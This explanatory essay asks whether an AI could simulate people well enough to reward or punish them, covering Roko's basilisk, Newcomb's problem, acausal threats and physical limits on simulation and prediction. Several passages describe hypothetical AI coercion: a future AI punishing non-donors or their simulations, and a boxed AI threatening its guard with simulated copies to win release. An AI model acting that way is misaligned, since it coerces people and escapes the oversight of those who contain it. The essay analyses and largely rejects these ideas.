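# Could an AI system simulate human minds well enough to reward or punish them?

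## What does it mean for an AI to reward or punish people through simulation?

Reward or punishment through simulation is an idea from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and from speculation about very capable AI. The idea is that an AI could influence a person it never meets by running a computer model of her and treating the model well or badly depending on how she behaved. A simulation here is a computation whose steps track those of another system at a chosen level of detail, such as the simulations of the atmosphere used to forecast weather. An emulation is a far more demanding kind of simulation, which models a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its thinking and behaviour.

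Most rewards and punishments don't require simulation. An AI that exists alongside a person can look up what she did in bank statements, letters or court files, and respond to her directly. A reader commenting on Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015) suggested that a future AI might thank people who had worked for a safer world by giving them a basic income of two million dollars instead of one, or by naming a street after them, much as a state pays a pension to the family of a dead soldier. Simulation matters only when something keeps the AI and the person apart. She may have died before anyone built the AI, or she may live too far away for any signal to pass between them. The AI then can't reward or punish her directly, and the nearest thing to her it could make is a model. People dispute whether the treatment of that model could give her, in her own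 lifetime, a reason to act differently.

### Roko's post and what became of it

The idea became famous through a July 2010 post on Less Wrong, a community blog about reasoning. The blog's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also did research on AI safety at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article hostile to Less Wrong but useful for its chronology, traces parts of the argument to two posts that Stuart Armstrong wrote that February and March, one of which introduced the idea of "acausal blackmail". On 22 July a regular contributor with the username Roko wrote about the guilt of donors who neglect their families for a cause. The next day he published a denser post about what a future AI might do to such donors.

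Roko's argument was aimed at Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Roko reasoned that such an AI would want to have been built sooner, because it could have saved people who died before it existed. So it might have "precommitted" (bound itself in advance) to punish those who knew about threats to humanity's survival but gave less than all their spare income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more. Roko granted that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everybody.

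The passage of the post that most accounts quote does not involve simulation. People who were donors in 2010 might still be alive when the AI exists, and it could reward or punish them based on records of what they did. According to RationalWiki, in the full post the AI would simulate a person to predict her behaviour, then punish the simulation for that behaviour in order to influence the original person. An AI might be able to make the prediction without being able to punish the simulation or influence the person through it.

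Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI, though people who retell the story usually leave this out. Bensinger recalls that when a commenter objected that such threats were more likely to turn a mob against the institute than to raise money for it, Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted a design that could not use negative incentives on the people trying to help.

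Other users mostly rejected the argument, mainly because they saw no reason for the AI to follow through on a threat or promise after people had already acted. By the time the AI exists, people have either given their money or kept it, so punishing them uses up resources and changes nothing. Yudkowsky also thought the argument wrong, and doubted that any human knew enough about such an AI for its threat to work. He was still furious, and within four hours he had rebuked Roko, partly in capitals, deleted the post with all its comments and banned the topic. He said at the time that the post was giving people nightmares. In later explanations, collected on the Alignment Forum's wiki page about the affair, he said he had feared that somebody might find a version of the idea that did work, and was indignant that Roko had posted it publicly while believing it could harm anyone who heard it. He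 later called the deletion a huge mistake.

The ban lasted until October 2015 and backfired. Outsiders took the censorship as a sign that Less Wrong's users believed the argument, and it kept those users from explaining why they did not. For several years RationalWiki was the main place to read about the argument. Its editors interpreted it as a plea to fund Yudkowsky's programme, a futurist version of Pascal's wager (the argument that one should live as a believer in case God exists, because the stakes are so high). Other outlets repeated this interpretation. Bensinger notes that none of them cites anyone who used the argument to raise money, and he attributes the confusion to a logical error. They missed that someone who asserts "if P, then Q" may be arguing against P. Roko argued that if people built this AI it would punish them, and concluded that they should not build it.

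The story still appealed to people despite this. In 2014, the magazine Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presented it as a dilemma about whether to help create an all-powerful being. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler studied it as implicit religion. The name "basilisk" comes from the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, by way of a David Langford story about images that destroy the minds of people who see them.

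It is hard to say how many people it frightened. In a 2016 survey of Less Wrong's scattered readership, 79.4 per cent of those who answered had never felt any anxiety about it, 8.8 per cent had, and another 11.8 per cent had "but only because I worry about everything". The respondents selected themselves, so the figures are a rough guide at best. RationalWiki sensibly advises anxious readers that therapists know how to treat worries that people have despite knowing they are unreasonable.

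### Newcomb's problem

The argument that a later agent could influence an earlier one borrows from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. In the puzzle, a system called the predictor sets two boxes in front of a player. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before she chooses, the predictor forecasts her choice. It puts $1 million in the opaque box if it forecasts that she will take only that one, and leaves it empty if it forecasts that she will take both. She knows all this, and she knows that the predictor is almost never wrong.

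| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes the opaque box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The money is already in place or already absent, and nothing she does now can move it. Yet if the predictor is reliable, the outcomes of $0 and $1,001,000 hardly ever happen. Players who take one box go home with a million, and players who take both go home with a thousand. (How reliable the predictor has to be before this matters is a separate calculation.)

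Under causal decision theory, an agent should judge an act by what it causes. Since her choice cannot cause the contents of the box, she should take both boxes. The Alignment Forum page describes this as the most popular theory among working decision theorists. Yudkowsky proposed a rival, timeless decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if she were settling the result of her reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs. If the predictor made its forecast by working through the same reasoning, her choice must match the forecast, so she should take only the opaque box and collect the million. The theory is unfinished. RationalWiki points out that Yudkowsky, in his 120-page paper on it, puts off stating the actual algorithm.

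The same split appears in the prisoner's dilemma, and this version leads more directly to Roko. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. If a player faces an exact copy of herself, both will make the same move, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperation looks plainly better. An agent who follows causal decision theory still defects, because she treats the copy's move as unaffected by her own, and defecting pays more against either move. An agent who follows timeless decision theory cooperates, provided she knows that the other player reasons as she does. The players don't need to communicate, so this would hold even if they lived a thousand years apart.

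Roko saw that the same lack of contact seems to permit threats. The Alignment Forum page illustrates this with two agents, Alice, who lives earlier, and Bob, who lives later. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has somehow read the program before anyone has run it. If she is certain that Bob will one day exist, she seems to have a reason to leave him the money. If Bob followed causal decision theory, she could ignore the threat, because he would see no point in spending resources on a decision already made, and she could read that in his program too. If he followed timeless decision theory, he might regard her decision and his as linked, like the moves of the two copies. This is an acausal threat, meaning a threat from an agent that cannot communicate with its target. It works only if each of them can predict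 the other.

Newcomb's predictor pays the real player based on a forecast, so it doesn't need a simulated person to reward.

### Three tasks under one word

Writers on this subject use "simulate" to mean three very different things: predicting a single choice, making a copy that cannot tell it is a copy, and recreating a particular person.

In Newcomb's puzzle, a predictor must foresee whether a player will take one box or two, and it might do so by emulating her whole brain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, pictures the predictor as running a simulation of the player. He finds it no more mysterious that her free will should govern the simulation's output than that it should govern the output of her own brain. The first reader to reply objected that this assumes prediction requires complete emulation. The objection seems right, since a waiter who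 has served a customer the same lunch for ten years can predict her order without modeling her neurons. But a prediction made this way doesn't include a simulated person, so the AI could reward or punish only the original.

Armstrong's February 2010 post "The AI in a box boxes you" illustrates the idea of an indistinguishable copy. A guard watches over an AI on an isolated computer and must decide whether to release it. The AI tells her that it is running many copies of her, each of whom seems to be sitting at the same desk with the same decision to make, and that it will treat the copies according to what they decide. If she believes this, she has reason to wonder whether she is the original or one of the simulations. Philosophers call this uncertainty about which of several indistinguishable beings one is "self-locating uncertainty". The guard and the AI exist at the same time but are separated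 by the box, whereas the separation in Roko's story is one of centuries.

The simulated copy serves its purpose only if it notices nothing wrong. The AI therefore has to simulate a mind and convincing surroundings, but it doesn't need an accurate account of the world beyond them. According to RationalWiki, Roko did not use this argument, though later discussions often combine it with his. The article adds that an AI with such powers could not prove that it was not in a simulation itself, put there by something more powerful to see how it would treat the people in its care.

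To reward or punish dead people, an AI would have to recreate them. Suppose an AI tried to reward a clerk who died two centuries before it was built. Simulating a convincing nineteenth-century clerk would not be enough, because the reward is meant for one particular man. The model would need high fidelity, which means it would have to reproduce much of the original's detail correctly, including his actual memories and temper. RationalWiki objects that this would require an enormous quantity of data that no longer exists, and that recovering it would mean reversing entropy, the scattering of energy and information by ordinary physical processes. Even if the reconstruction were perfect, people would still disagree about whether it was the clerk or somebody exactly like him.

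Roko's scenario, when applied to people long dead, requires recreating them but may require little prediction. A surviving list of donors would be better evidence of whether someone gave money to a cause in 2010 than any model of their brain.

### The size objection

Many people independently raise the size objection, which holds that the threat is empty because a machine able to simulate everyone faithfully would have to be larger than the universe. Gwern gives the core of this argument in *Simulation Inferences* while discussing whether our own universe is a simulation. If a simulated universe takes *n* units of space and time, the simulator must have at least *n* + 1, because the simulator includes the thing it simulates, and "how could something be larger than itself?" The Less Wrong post *To MIRI-style folk, you can’t simulate the universe from the beginning* makes the point with Laplace's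 demon, an imaginary intellect that calculates the whole past and future from the position and momentum of every atom. However clever the demon is, it cannot fit inside the universe it is trying to simulate.

The objection to Roko starts from the premise that an AI must model people faithfully to reward or punish them through simulation. People respond to their surroundings, and those surroundings respond to others further out, so a faithful model of everyone has to include everything. A model that keeps every detail of a thing needs at least as many parts as the thing has. But the AI and its computers are only part of the universe, so the AI would have to be bigger than the universe that contains it, which is absurd.

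Popular versions tend to mix in a second argument, about chaos. The High Net Worth Playbook, a newsletter, tells readers not to worry because tiny errors in measuring something like humidity grow until a weather forecast is worthless. It argues that because nobody can determine the exact initial conditions of the universe, any attempt to simulate it must fail. This argument is separate from the one about size, because a larger computer could in principle solve a shortage of room but would not supply the missing measurements. The Less Wrong post also conflates the two arguments.

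One reply to the size objection is that the AI would only need to model some people. Roko's threat concerns donors, so it doesn't require simulating other planets. In discussing whether advanced civilisations might simulate their ancestors, the philosopher Preston Greene gives what he calls a conservative estimate that a single computer, built on mechanisms already understood, could simulate all of human history a million times every second. If that is anywhere near right, computing power is no obstacle to running human minds. But an AI would also have to know which minds to run, and a computer that could simulate billions of believable people might still lack the information needed to simulate the clerk accurately.

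The other reply is that the AI can leave out detail. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the motion of each molecule. This is called coarse-graining, which means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables, each standing for many detailed states. Rapaport (2023) defends something close to this in response to a book by Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. He answers that they show this only for current mathematical techniques, and that a perfect model may be unnecessary and even unhelpful. But he is asking whether machines can be intelligent, and a model good enough for that could still be a poor likeness of any given person. The reply is therefore strongest for prediction, which requires the model to get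 only one answer right, and weakest for recreation, because the discarded detail may be part of what made the person who she was.

The comments under the Less Wrong post combine the two replies. One reader, whose proposal for safe AI was among those the post criticised, wrote that she did not know what her neighbour had been thinking at noon the day before, but could still make sensible guesses. He was more likely to have been thinking about French things than Korean ones, and about his own family than hers. Such guesses come from a world model, which is whatever an agent stores about its surroundings and uses to predict them. An agent with more information could keep refining the guesses without simulating the universe from its beginning.

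The post's author accepted that this rescued the proposal, but still denied that any computer would ever recover the air temperature at a chosen point above the sea, to five decimal places, at the moment the apple hit Newton's head. The author was much less sceptical about people, arguing that the past is probably distinctive enough "at the level of humans who had any significant impact on history" for simulations of ancestors to be possible, given the right simplifications. That argument does not cover the clerk, who had no such impact.

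## Would a computer that simulates the universe have to be larger than the universe?

The size objection is persuasive because each of its steps sounds obvious on its own. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. A faithful simulation keeps a distinct record for each possible state of the thing it simulates.
2. The computer is a proper part of the universe, meaning that the universe also contains other things.
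3. The computer's memory is finite.
4. To simulate every mind, the computer has to simulate everything.

If the first three premises hold, no computer can faithfully simulate the whole universe that contains it. Only the last premise is about minds, and without it the argument is irrelevant to whether an AI could reward or punish anybody.

### Counting states and records

A bit is a single yes-or-no distinction, such as whether a switch is on or off. One switch has two states, two switches have four, and *N* switches have 2ᴺ. Physicists reverse this calculation for real objects, working out the number of bits from the number of states. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, for example, defines the number of bits in the universe as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states available to it.

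A computer's memory is also a row of switches, so a memory of *M* bits can hold any one of 2ᴹ different records. If *M* is smaller than *N*, there are more states than records, so at least two states of the world must share a record. On average, each record must cover 2ᴺ / 2ᴹ = 2ᴺ⁻ᴹ states.

Consider a world of 10 switches and a computer with 3 bits of memory, and suppose for now that the memory is outside the world. The world has 1,024 possible states and the memory can hold only 8 different records, so each record covers 128 states on average. If all the states are equally likely, the computer has at most a 1 in 128 chance of naming the right one from its record alone. A cleverer computer can't do better, because this limit holds however the computer assigns records to states. Forecasting is no easier if the laws of this world never turn two different states into the same state, because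 128 states that share a record then lead to 128 different futures, and the computer still has only one record for all of them.

The average is fixed, but the computer doesn't have to divide the states evenly among its records. It could give seven states a record each and group the other 1,017 under the eighth. If the world is nearly always in one of those seven states, the computer's record will nearly always be enough to identify the exact state. If the computer only has to report whether the first switch is on, one bit is enough. The counting step therefore rules out only a computer that has to represent every possible state in full detail.

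The counting argument also gives a slightly weaker result than people usually quote. It shows that a computer must be at least as large as the world it simulates, but it does not require the extra unit in Gwern's *n* + 1. If a memory has as many bits as the world, it can store a distinct record of every state. By this argument, a computer that is only part of the world is still too small to simulate all of it.

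### How many bits the universe has

Real objects aren't made of switches, and it might seem that they hold unlimited detail, since a particle could be at any of infinitely many positions. Physics appears to rule this out. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that the entropy of any system has a ceiling, which depends on its energy and its size:

*S* ≤ 2π*kER* / *ħc*

Here *S* is the entropy, *E* is the total energy (including the energy locked up in mass), and *R* is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system. The other symbols are constants of nature: *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic states a system could be in. Dividing it by *k* ln 2 therefore converts it into bits:

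bits ≤ 2π*ER* / (*ħc* ln 2)

For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only black holes reach this limit, and ordinary matter holds far less. Gwern quotes a figure of about 10³¹ bits for an "ultimate laptop", an imaginary machine of the same mass and volume that works at the limits of physics.

In 2002 the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd worked out similar limits for the universe as a whole. *Computational capacity of the universe* first estimates how much computing the contents of the region from which light has had time to reach us could have done. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with energy *E* can carry out at most 2*E*/π*ħ* elementary operations per second. Lloyd takes the density of the universe as about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and its age as about 10¹⁰ years. Multiplying the region's energy by the age and dividing by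 *ħ* gives roughly 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang.

Lloyd counts the bits by imagining all matter converted into radiation, the arrangement with the most entropy, and gets about 10⁹⁰. If gravity can also store information, the maximum rises to about 10¹²⁰ bits, although Lloyd warns that a reliable figure requires a quantum theory of gravity. *The Observer World* (2026) gives 10¹²² bits and 10¹²¹ operations for the observable universe. Lloyd's estimates are so rough that these newer figures hardly conflict with them.

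Lloyd's numbers are an upper limit on what a computer made from all the matter in the universe could have done, and a lower limit on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. According to Lloyd, a quantum computer can simulate another quantum system using the same number of bits as the system has. A computer made from everything in the universe would therefore be just large enough to simulate it. Existing computers are far too small. Lloyd's deliberately generous estimate for all the computers in the world in 2001 was 10²¹ bits.

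"Larger" in this argument means able to hold more bits, not physically wider. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, point out that a black hole one centimetre across could in theory hold 10⁶⁶ bits. Its capacity grows with its surface area, so a black hole ten million kilometres across, about seven times as wide as the Sun, could match the 10⁹⁰ bits of all the matter in the visible universe. Neukart and colleagues argue that such a computer would still be too small, because a faithful simulation would have to include the universe's own black holes, which also hold a great deal of information. This reply is fair if the simulation must cover the entire universe, but it doesn't imply that the computer would have to extend past the furthest galaxies.

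### A computer that has to simulate itself

So far, the 3-bit memory has been outside the 10-switch world. If it is inside, three of the ten switches are the memory and the other seven are its surroundings. Those seven have 128 possible states, but the computer still has only 8 records, so each record must represent 16 states on average. To give every state of its surroundings a separate record, the computer would need at least five of the ten switches. In general, it would have to be at least half of its universe, and its records would still not include its own state.

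Neukart and colleagues distinguish a "simulation from within", which includes the computer running it, from a "simulation from without", in which the computer's own state is separate from whatever it is simulating. A simulation from within seems to lead to an infinite regress, because the simulated universe contains a simulated computer, which runs its own simulation of the universe, which contains another computer, and so on. A map lying on the ground in the country it depicts would have the same problem if it had to show every object there, because it would have to show itself, with a smaller map on it. Neukart and colleagues conclude that the computer must run out of resources somewhere in the series, and that simulation from within is therefore impossible.

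The mathematician and physicist David Wolpert shows in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* that the regress alone does not make such a simulation impossible. (He published a later version as *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025).) He relies on the logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. Suppose that *Q* is any procedure a computer can carry out on two inputs, some data *x* and the text of a program. The theorem guarantees that there is a program *e* which, when it runs on *x* alone, gives the same output as *Q* would give for *x* and *e*. A programmer can therefore write a program as though it already had its own complete text. Wolpert mentions that the same theorem explains why computer viruses, which have to copy themselves, are possible.

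He applies it by dividing a universe into a computer and everything else. Let *w* be the state of everything else at the start. Let *Q*(*w*, *n*) be the state of the whole universe after some chosen length of time, computer included, if the computer began with program *n*. If the laws of this universe are computable, then *Q* is a procedure that a computer can carry out, and Kleene's theorem supplies a program *n*\* for which

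output of *n*\* on *w* = *Q*(*w*, *n*\*)

When somebody loads *n*\* into the computer and gives it a description of the surroundings, the computer will eventually print the state of the whole universe at the chosen moment, including the computer's own state as it was running *n*\* at that moment.

One of Wolpert's examples helps explain this. The computer receives a target time and a description of its surroundings, then only counts steps until that time. Its memory at the target time is very easy to describe because it holds only the target time, the description and the counter. The computer then calculates the state of its surroundings at the target time and adds this to its memory. Its memory now contains a complete account of the universe at the target time, without an endless series of maps. Wolpert admits that this is a mild form of cheating. He also describes a computer that keeps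 calculating throughout. Each of its answers describes the universe, including the computer, at the moment it finished the previous answer.

In all these cases the answer arrives after the moment it describes, and Wolpert proves that it must. If the computer finished early and kept the answer in its memory, the answer would have to describe both the surroundings and that memory at the target time, so it would have to be longer than itself. Neukart and colleagues make a similar claim, that no computer can run an exact simulation of its own universe faster than the universe itself runs. They argue that a computer that finished early would start its next job, which would falsify its prediction about itself. Their reasoning has a gap, because an accurate prediction would have included the next job. Lateness is only a problem for forecasting, so it would not hamper an AI modeling people who had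 already died.

Wolpert's result is compatible with the counting step because he gives his computer a memory that is finite at every moment but can always grow, while its surroundings have a fixed and finite number of states. His busier computer needs the extra memory because it keeps all its earlier answers, and each new one makes the total longer. In a universe limited to 10¹²⁰ bits, it would eventually run out of memory. Wolpert has therefore removed the paradox from the idea of a computer that simulates itself, but he hasn't shown that such a computer would fit in a finite universe.

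His other assumptions matter too. The laws have to be deterministic and computable, and the part of the universe that he models has to be isolated from the rest. He says plainly that he is asking what is logically possible, and not what the physics of our universe permits. He leaves open whether quantum mechanics forbids self-simulation altogether, because the "no-cloning" theorem rules out making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. (The limits on prediction that he proved in 2008 are a separate matter, and apply to machines of any size.)

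*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) rejects the assumption that the laws of physics are computable. It claims that no algorithm can reproduce all of physical reality, so a complete simulation of the universe is logically impossible however large the computer is. If true, this would be a much stronger objection than the one about size. But the argument depends on adding to physics a "truth predicate", a rule that marks statements as true and that by definition escapes formal verification. Adding it comes close to assuming the conclusion that algorithms miss something, so the argument gives no reason to accept that conclusion to a reader who doesn't already accept the predicate.

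### Short programs, skipped work and slow machines

One could also argue from the simplicity of natural laws that the computer need not be larger than the universe. If physicists could one day write the laws of the universe in a few lines, it seems odd that a computer would need a memory the size of the universe to apply them.

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows why a computer that simulates the universe might have to be larger than the universe. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each of which is alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A programmer can write these rules in a few lines, but a computer that runs the game in the ordinary way on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells has to keep a million bits in memory, one for each cell.

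A simple beginning allows a short description. If the grid started from a simple pattern, then "that pattern, a billion steps later" describes its present state completely. Computer scientists call the length of the shortest program that produces some output its Kolmogorov complexity, and by this measure the first million digits of π are very simple. The counting step doesn't rule out such descriptions, because a world with one known beginning and deterministic laws has only one possible state at each moment, which leaves no other states to distinguish it from. However, finding out whether a particular cell is alive requires running the program, which takes memory.

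A commenter on *To MIRI-style folk, you can't simulate the universe from the beginning* used this point to defend the idea of simulating the real past. The commenter argued that our past, however chaotic, was a single computation, and that a later computer with enough space could run it again. In the same way, an agent living inside the Game of Life could build an exact simulation of its own past. The commenter also argued that the space might exist, because the region we could affect in the future is much larger than the region that has affected us. Lloyd's formula gives this some support. In it, the number of bits in matter grows as the age of the universe to the power of 1.5, so a universe twice as old as ours would have nearly three times as many bits within its horizon. But the formula assumes that matter governs how the universe expands, and astronomers have found that the expansion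 is speeding up, which carries distant galaxies out of reach.

The post's author replied that there would never be room, because the project would take "astronomically huge amounts of waste". The commenter conceded that a computer would first have to discover the exact starting state of the universe, which might take an impossibly long search, and that quantum mechanics might make the plan unworkable. So the size objection is weaker against simulating the past than against simulating the present, but the practical obstacles are at least as bad.

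A computer can also avoid repeating the same calculations. The programmer Bill Gosper invented an algorithm called Hashlife that does this for the Game of Life. It divides the grid into square blocks and stores each distinct block only once. After calculating what the middle of a block will look like some number of steps later, it stores the result and reuses it whenever the same block reappears. Because it builds large blocks out of smaller ones, it can sometimes advance millions of steps at once. Gwern cites Hashlife as evidence that a simulation need not be as wasteful as a universe that "mindlessly recalculates again and again".

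How much Hashlife saves depends on how repetitive the pattern is. A block of 4 by 4 cells has only 65,536 possible patterns, so a large grid is bound to repeat many of them. A block of 8 by 8 cells has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and on a random grid of any practical size hardly any will appear twice. The algorithm then fills its memory with blocks it never reuses, and does worse than a plain simulation. We should expect this from the counting step, because no compression method can shorten every pattern. Our universe is far from random. It has countless identical atoms and large stretches of nearly empty space, so a simulator could probably save a good deal, though nobody knows how much it could save without making mistakes.

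A computer that takes a thousand years to simulate one second does fewer operations per second than one that runs in real time, and anyone inside the simulation would notice nothing. So a lack of speed doesn't make a simulation impossible in principle, provided that the computer lasts long enough. But running slowly doesn't reduce the amount of memory needed, because the computer still has to store the state it is working on.

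A computer can avoid storing the full history of a simulation if it takes more time. *On the Holographic Geometry of Deterministic Computation* (2025) describes a way to re-run a deterministic computation using memory that grows only as the square root of the total work. The computer discards intermediate results, keeps summaries of the boundaries between stretches of the computation, and recomputes the rest whenever it needs it. For example, a row of 1,000 cells that runs for 1,000 steps has a full history of a million entries. The square root of a million is 1,000, so, leaving aside constants and smaller factors, the method needs only as much memory as the present row takes up. The computer doesn't have to store the other 999 rows, but it has to repeat work, and it still needs access to the starting state.

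A slow computer could also simulate people one after another, reusing the same memory for each. This would save a lot of memory, but only if the computer can simulate each person separately, which someone who makes the size objection denies.

### A computer outside the universe, or in an infinite one

If the computer is outside the universe it simulates, the counting step raises no difficulty, because the outer universe may have more bits. Wolpert proves that any universe that can contain a general-purpose computer can simulate any universe whose laws are computable. This result is much easier to prove than the one about self-simulation. He again assumes that the computer can have as much memory as it needs.

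People sometimes overlook the difference between these cases when they discuss whether we live in a simulation. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues from the link between information and energy that we almost certainly don't. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a response to his paper, accepts that his calculations show that a universe like ours could not simulate another like it, but denies that this affects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. The response seems right that a limit on computers in our universe needn't apply to computers elsewhere. But an AI that people built would be inside our universe, so Vazza's finding does support the size objection.

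If the universe is infinite, a part of it doesn't have to be smaller than the whole. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since each whole number pairs with its double. In the same way, an infinite computer could fill only part of an infinite universe and still have a separate record for every bit of it. But nobody could finish building such a computer. Signals travel no faster than light, so only a finite region can have contributed to any computer by a given date, and the computer's memory at that date is finite.

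An infinite universe might still help the simulator, because everyone who has ever lived has lived on or near Earth. If there is usable matter elsewhere, a computer could have far more bits than the Earth does, and the counting step would then not rule out a distinct record for every state of the planet. The same is true of a large finite universe. Neukart and colleagues think it is impossible to simulate the whole universe from within, but they see no contradiction in simulating a single galaxy, as long as the simulation leaves out the computer running it.

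### What the size objection proves

The counting step proves that a computer with *M* bits of memory cannot keep a distinct record for every possible state of anything with more than *M* bits. So no computer that is only part of a finite universe, and no AI running on one, can do this for the whole universe down to the last particle. If the computer has fewer than half of the universe's bits, it cannot do this even for the rest of the universe. No future technology will change these limits, because they follow from arithmetic.

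The weak premise is the last one on the list, that simulating every mind requires simulating everything. People respond to their surroundings, but this does not mean a model must include those surroundings in full. A star in a distant galaxy affects a person on Earth through a little light and a tiny gravitational pull. To reproduce this effect, a model may need only a dot in the night sky, or nothing at all if she never looks up.

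Neukart and colleagues cite a serious objection from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, that a simulator can't in general ignore what happens over short distances and still get the large-scale behaviour right. The weather is an example, because it is chaotic. Climate models work on a scale of tens of kilometres, so researchers have to substitute something for the smaller processes the models leave out, and they know whether the substitute works only because they can check it against observations. Hossenfelder also asks what kind of program could recognise when a conscious being is about to look at something and fill in the missing detail fast enough that the being never notices an inconsistency.

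Her argument shows that leaving things out is difficult and can go wrong, especially if the simulated person has to find her surroundings convincing, but it doesn't show that a simulation must include everything. Neukart and colleagues observe that an engine's workings don't seem to depend much on what its individual quarks are doing. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) argues that any realistic simulation of a civilisation's ancestors would probably be an efficient approximation, because physical limits on computing would prevent even a very advanced civilisation from copying every event perfectly. If an AI models only some people, at some chosen level of detail, its memory should be compared with the number of bits in those models rather than the 10⁹⁰ bits in the rest of the universe.

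## Can a person be unpredictable to a machine of any size?

More memory does not help a machine forecast what someone will do if that person reads the forecast and is determined to prove it wrong. Suppose a machine must print 0 or 1 at noon to forecast which of two buttons a woman will press at one o'clock. She reads the forecast and presses the other button, so the forecast is wrong whichever number the machine prints.

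### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world without chance, no predictor that belongs to the world could forecast everything in it. Takács traces Popper's argument that a predictor cannot forecast itself to the logician Kurt Gödel's work. In 1960 Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, applied a similar idea to what a person ought to believe. He argued that if an observer calculated a woman's choice from the state of her brain and she came to believe the result, her brain would no longer be in the state used for the calculation, so she has no reason to treat the choice as settled before she makes it. MacKay accepted that the observer could still be right if he didn't tell her the prediction.

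The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers use the term "embedded predictability" for the idea that some part of a universe could forecast all of that universe's future events. The two buttons show that no part could. An observer outside the universe could work out that the machine will print 0 and that the woman will then press 1. The machine might work this out too, but it can't print the 1 without changing what she does. This doesn't depend on her having free will, because a circuit that turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0 would have the same effect. Takács goes further and claims that an omniscient predictor is impossible even as an abstract, "Platonic" being. That seems too strong, because the contradiction disappears if the forecast never reaches the woman.

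In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is hidden from the player until she chooses. If the opaque box were made of glass, a contrary player could take both boxes whenever she saw the million and only one whenever she saw nothing, and the predictor would be wrong every time. She can't use this strategy with an opaque box because she doesn't know which forecast to contradict. An AI modeling someone who died before it was built is even less vulnerable to this strategy, because she can never read its forecast.

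People can also learn of a forecast without anyone announcing it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives the example of an insurer who rejects a driver because of his record. The driver realises that the insurer expects him to crash, takes more care, and proves the insurer wrong. Scriven thinks even a secret forecast can fail if the person cares more about proving it wrong than about anything else at stake, knows all the information behind it, and can work it out before she has to choose. She can then calculate the forecast and do the opposite.

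The last of these conditions makes Scriven's argument depend on the machine's size after all. A person can't repeat the calculations of a machine vastly more powerful than her brain, and she is unlikely to have all the information it has about her.

She can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If she has *n* options and picks one with a fair random device, no predictor can expect to be right more than one time in *n*. Scriven recommends a quantum device, which on the usual understanding of quantum theory nobody can predict even in principle. This works against good predictors as well as perfect ones, and against sealed forecasts, but only for choices she actually leaves to the device. A machine might still predict that she will use it. Robert Nozick, the philosopher who made Newcomb's problem famous, stipulated in a footnote that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the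 player to randomise.

A machine could also forecast how often she will do something. Scriven replies that if it predicts she will choose from the first half of her options *r* per cent of the time, she can do so 100 − *r* per cent of the time instead. But if the forecast is 50 per cent, this policy makes it true, although such a forecast is no better than chance at predicting any single choice.

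### A question that every machine gets wrong

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a more general limit that applies to prediction, observation and memory. He considers all the histories that the laws of a universe allow, and writes *u* for a single history. An "inference device" is a pair of functions. *X*(*u*) describes how the device was set up in history *u*, including its program, data and the question it has to answer. *Y*(*u*) is its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. It must answer yes in some histories and no in others.

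Let Γ(*u*) be some fact about the universe, such as which button a woman presses. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can have, there is a setup *x* for which

*Y*(*u*) = +1 exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ, in every history where *X*(*u*) = *x*.

For each question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?", someone can set up the device so that it is guaranteed to answer correctly. How it gets the answer doesn't matter.

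Every device fails on some question, such as "Will your answer to this question be no?" The correct answer is yes in exactly those histories where the device answers no, so to be right it would need *Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*), which is impossible when *Y* is either +1 or −1. The device is therefore wrong in every history, however anyone sets it up.

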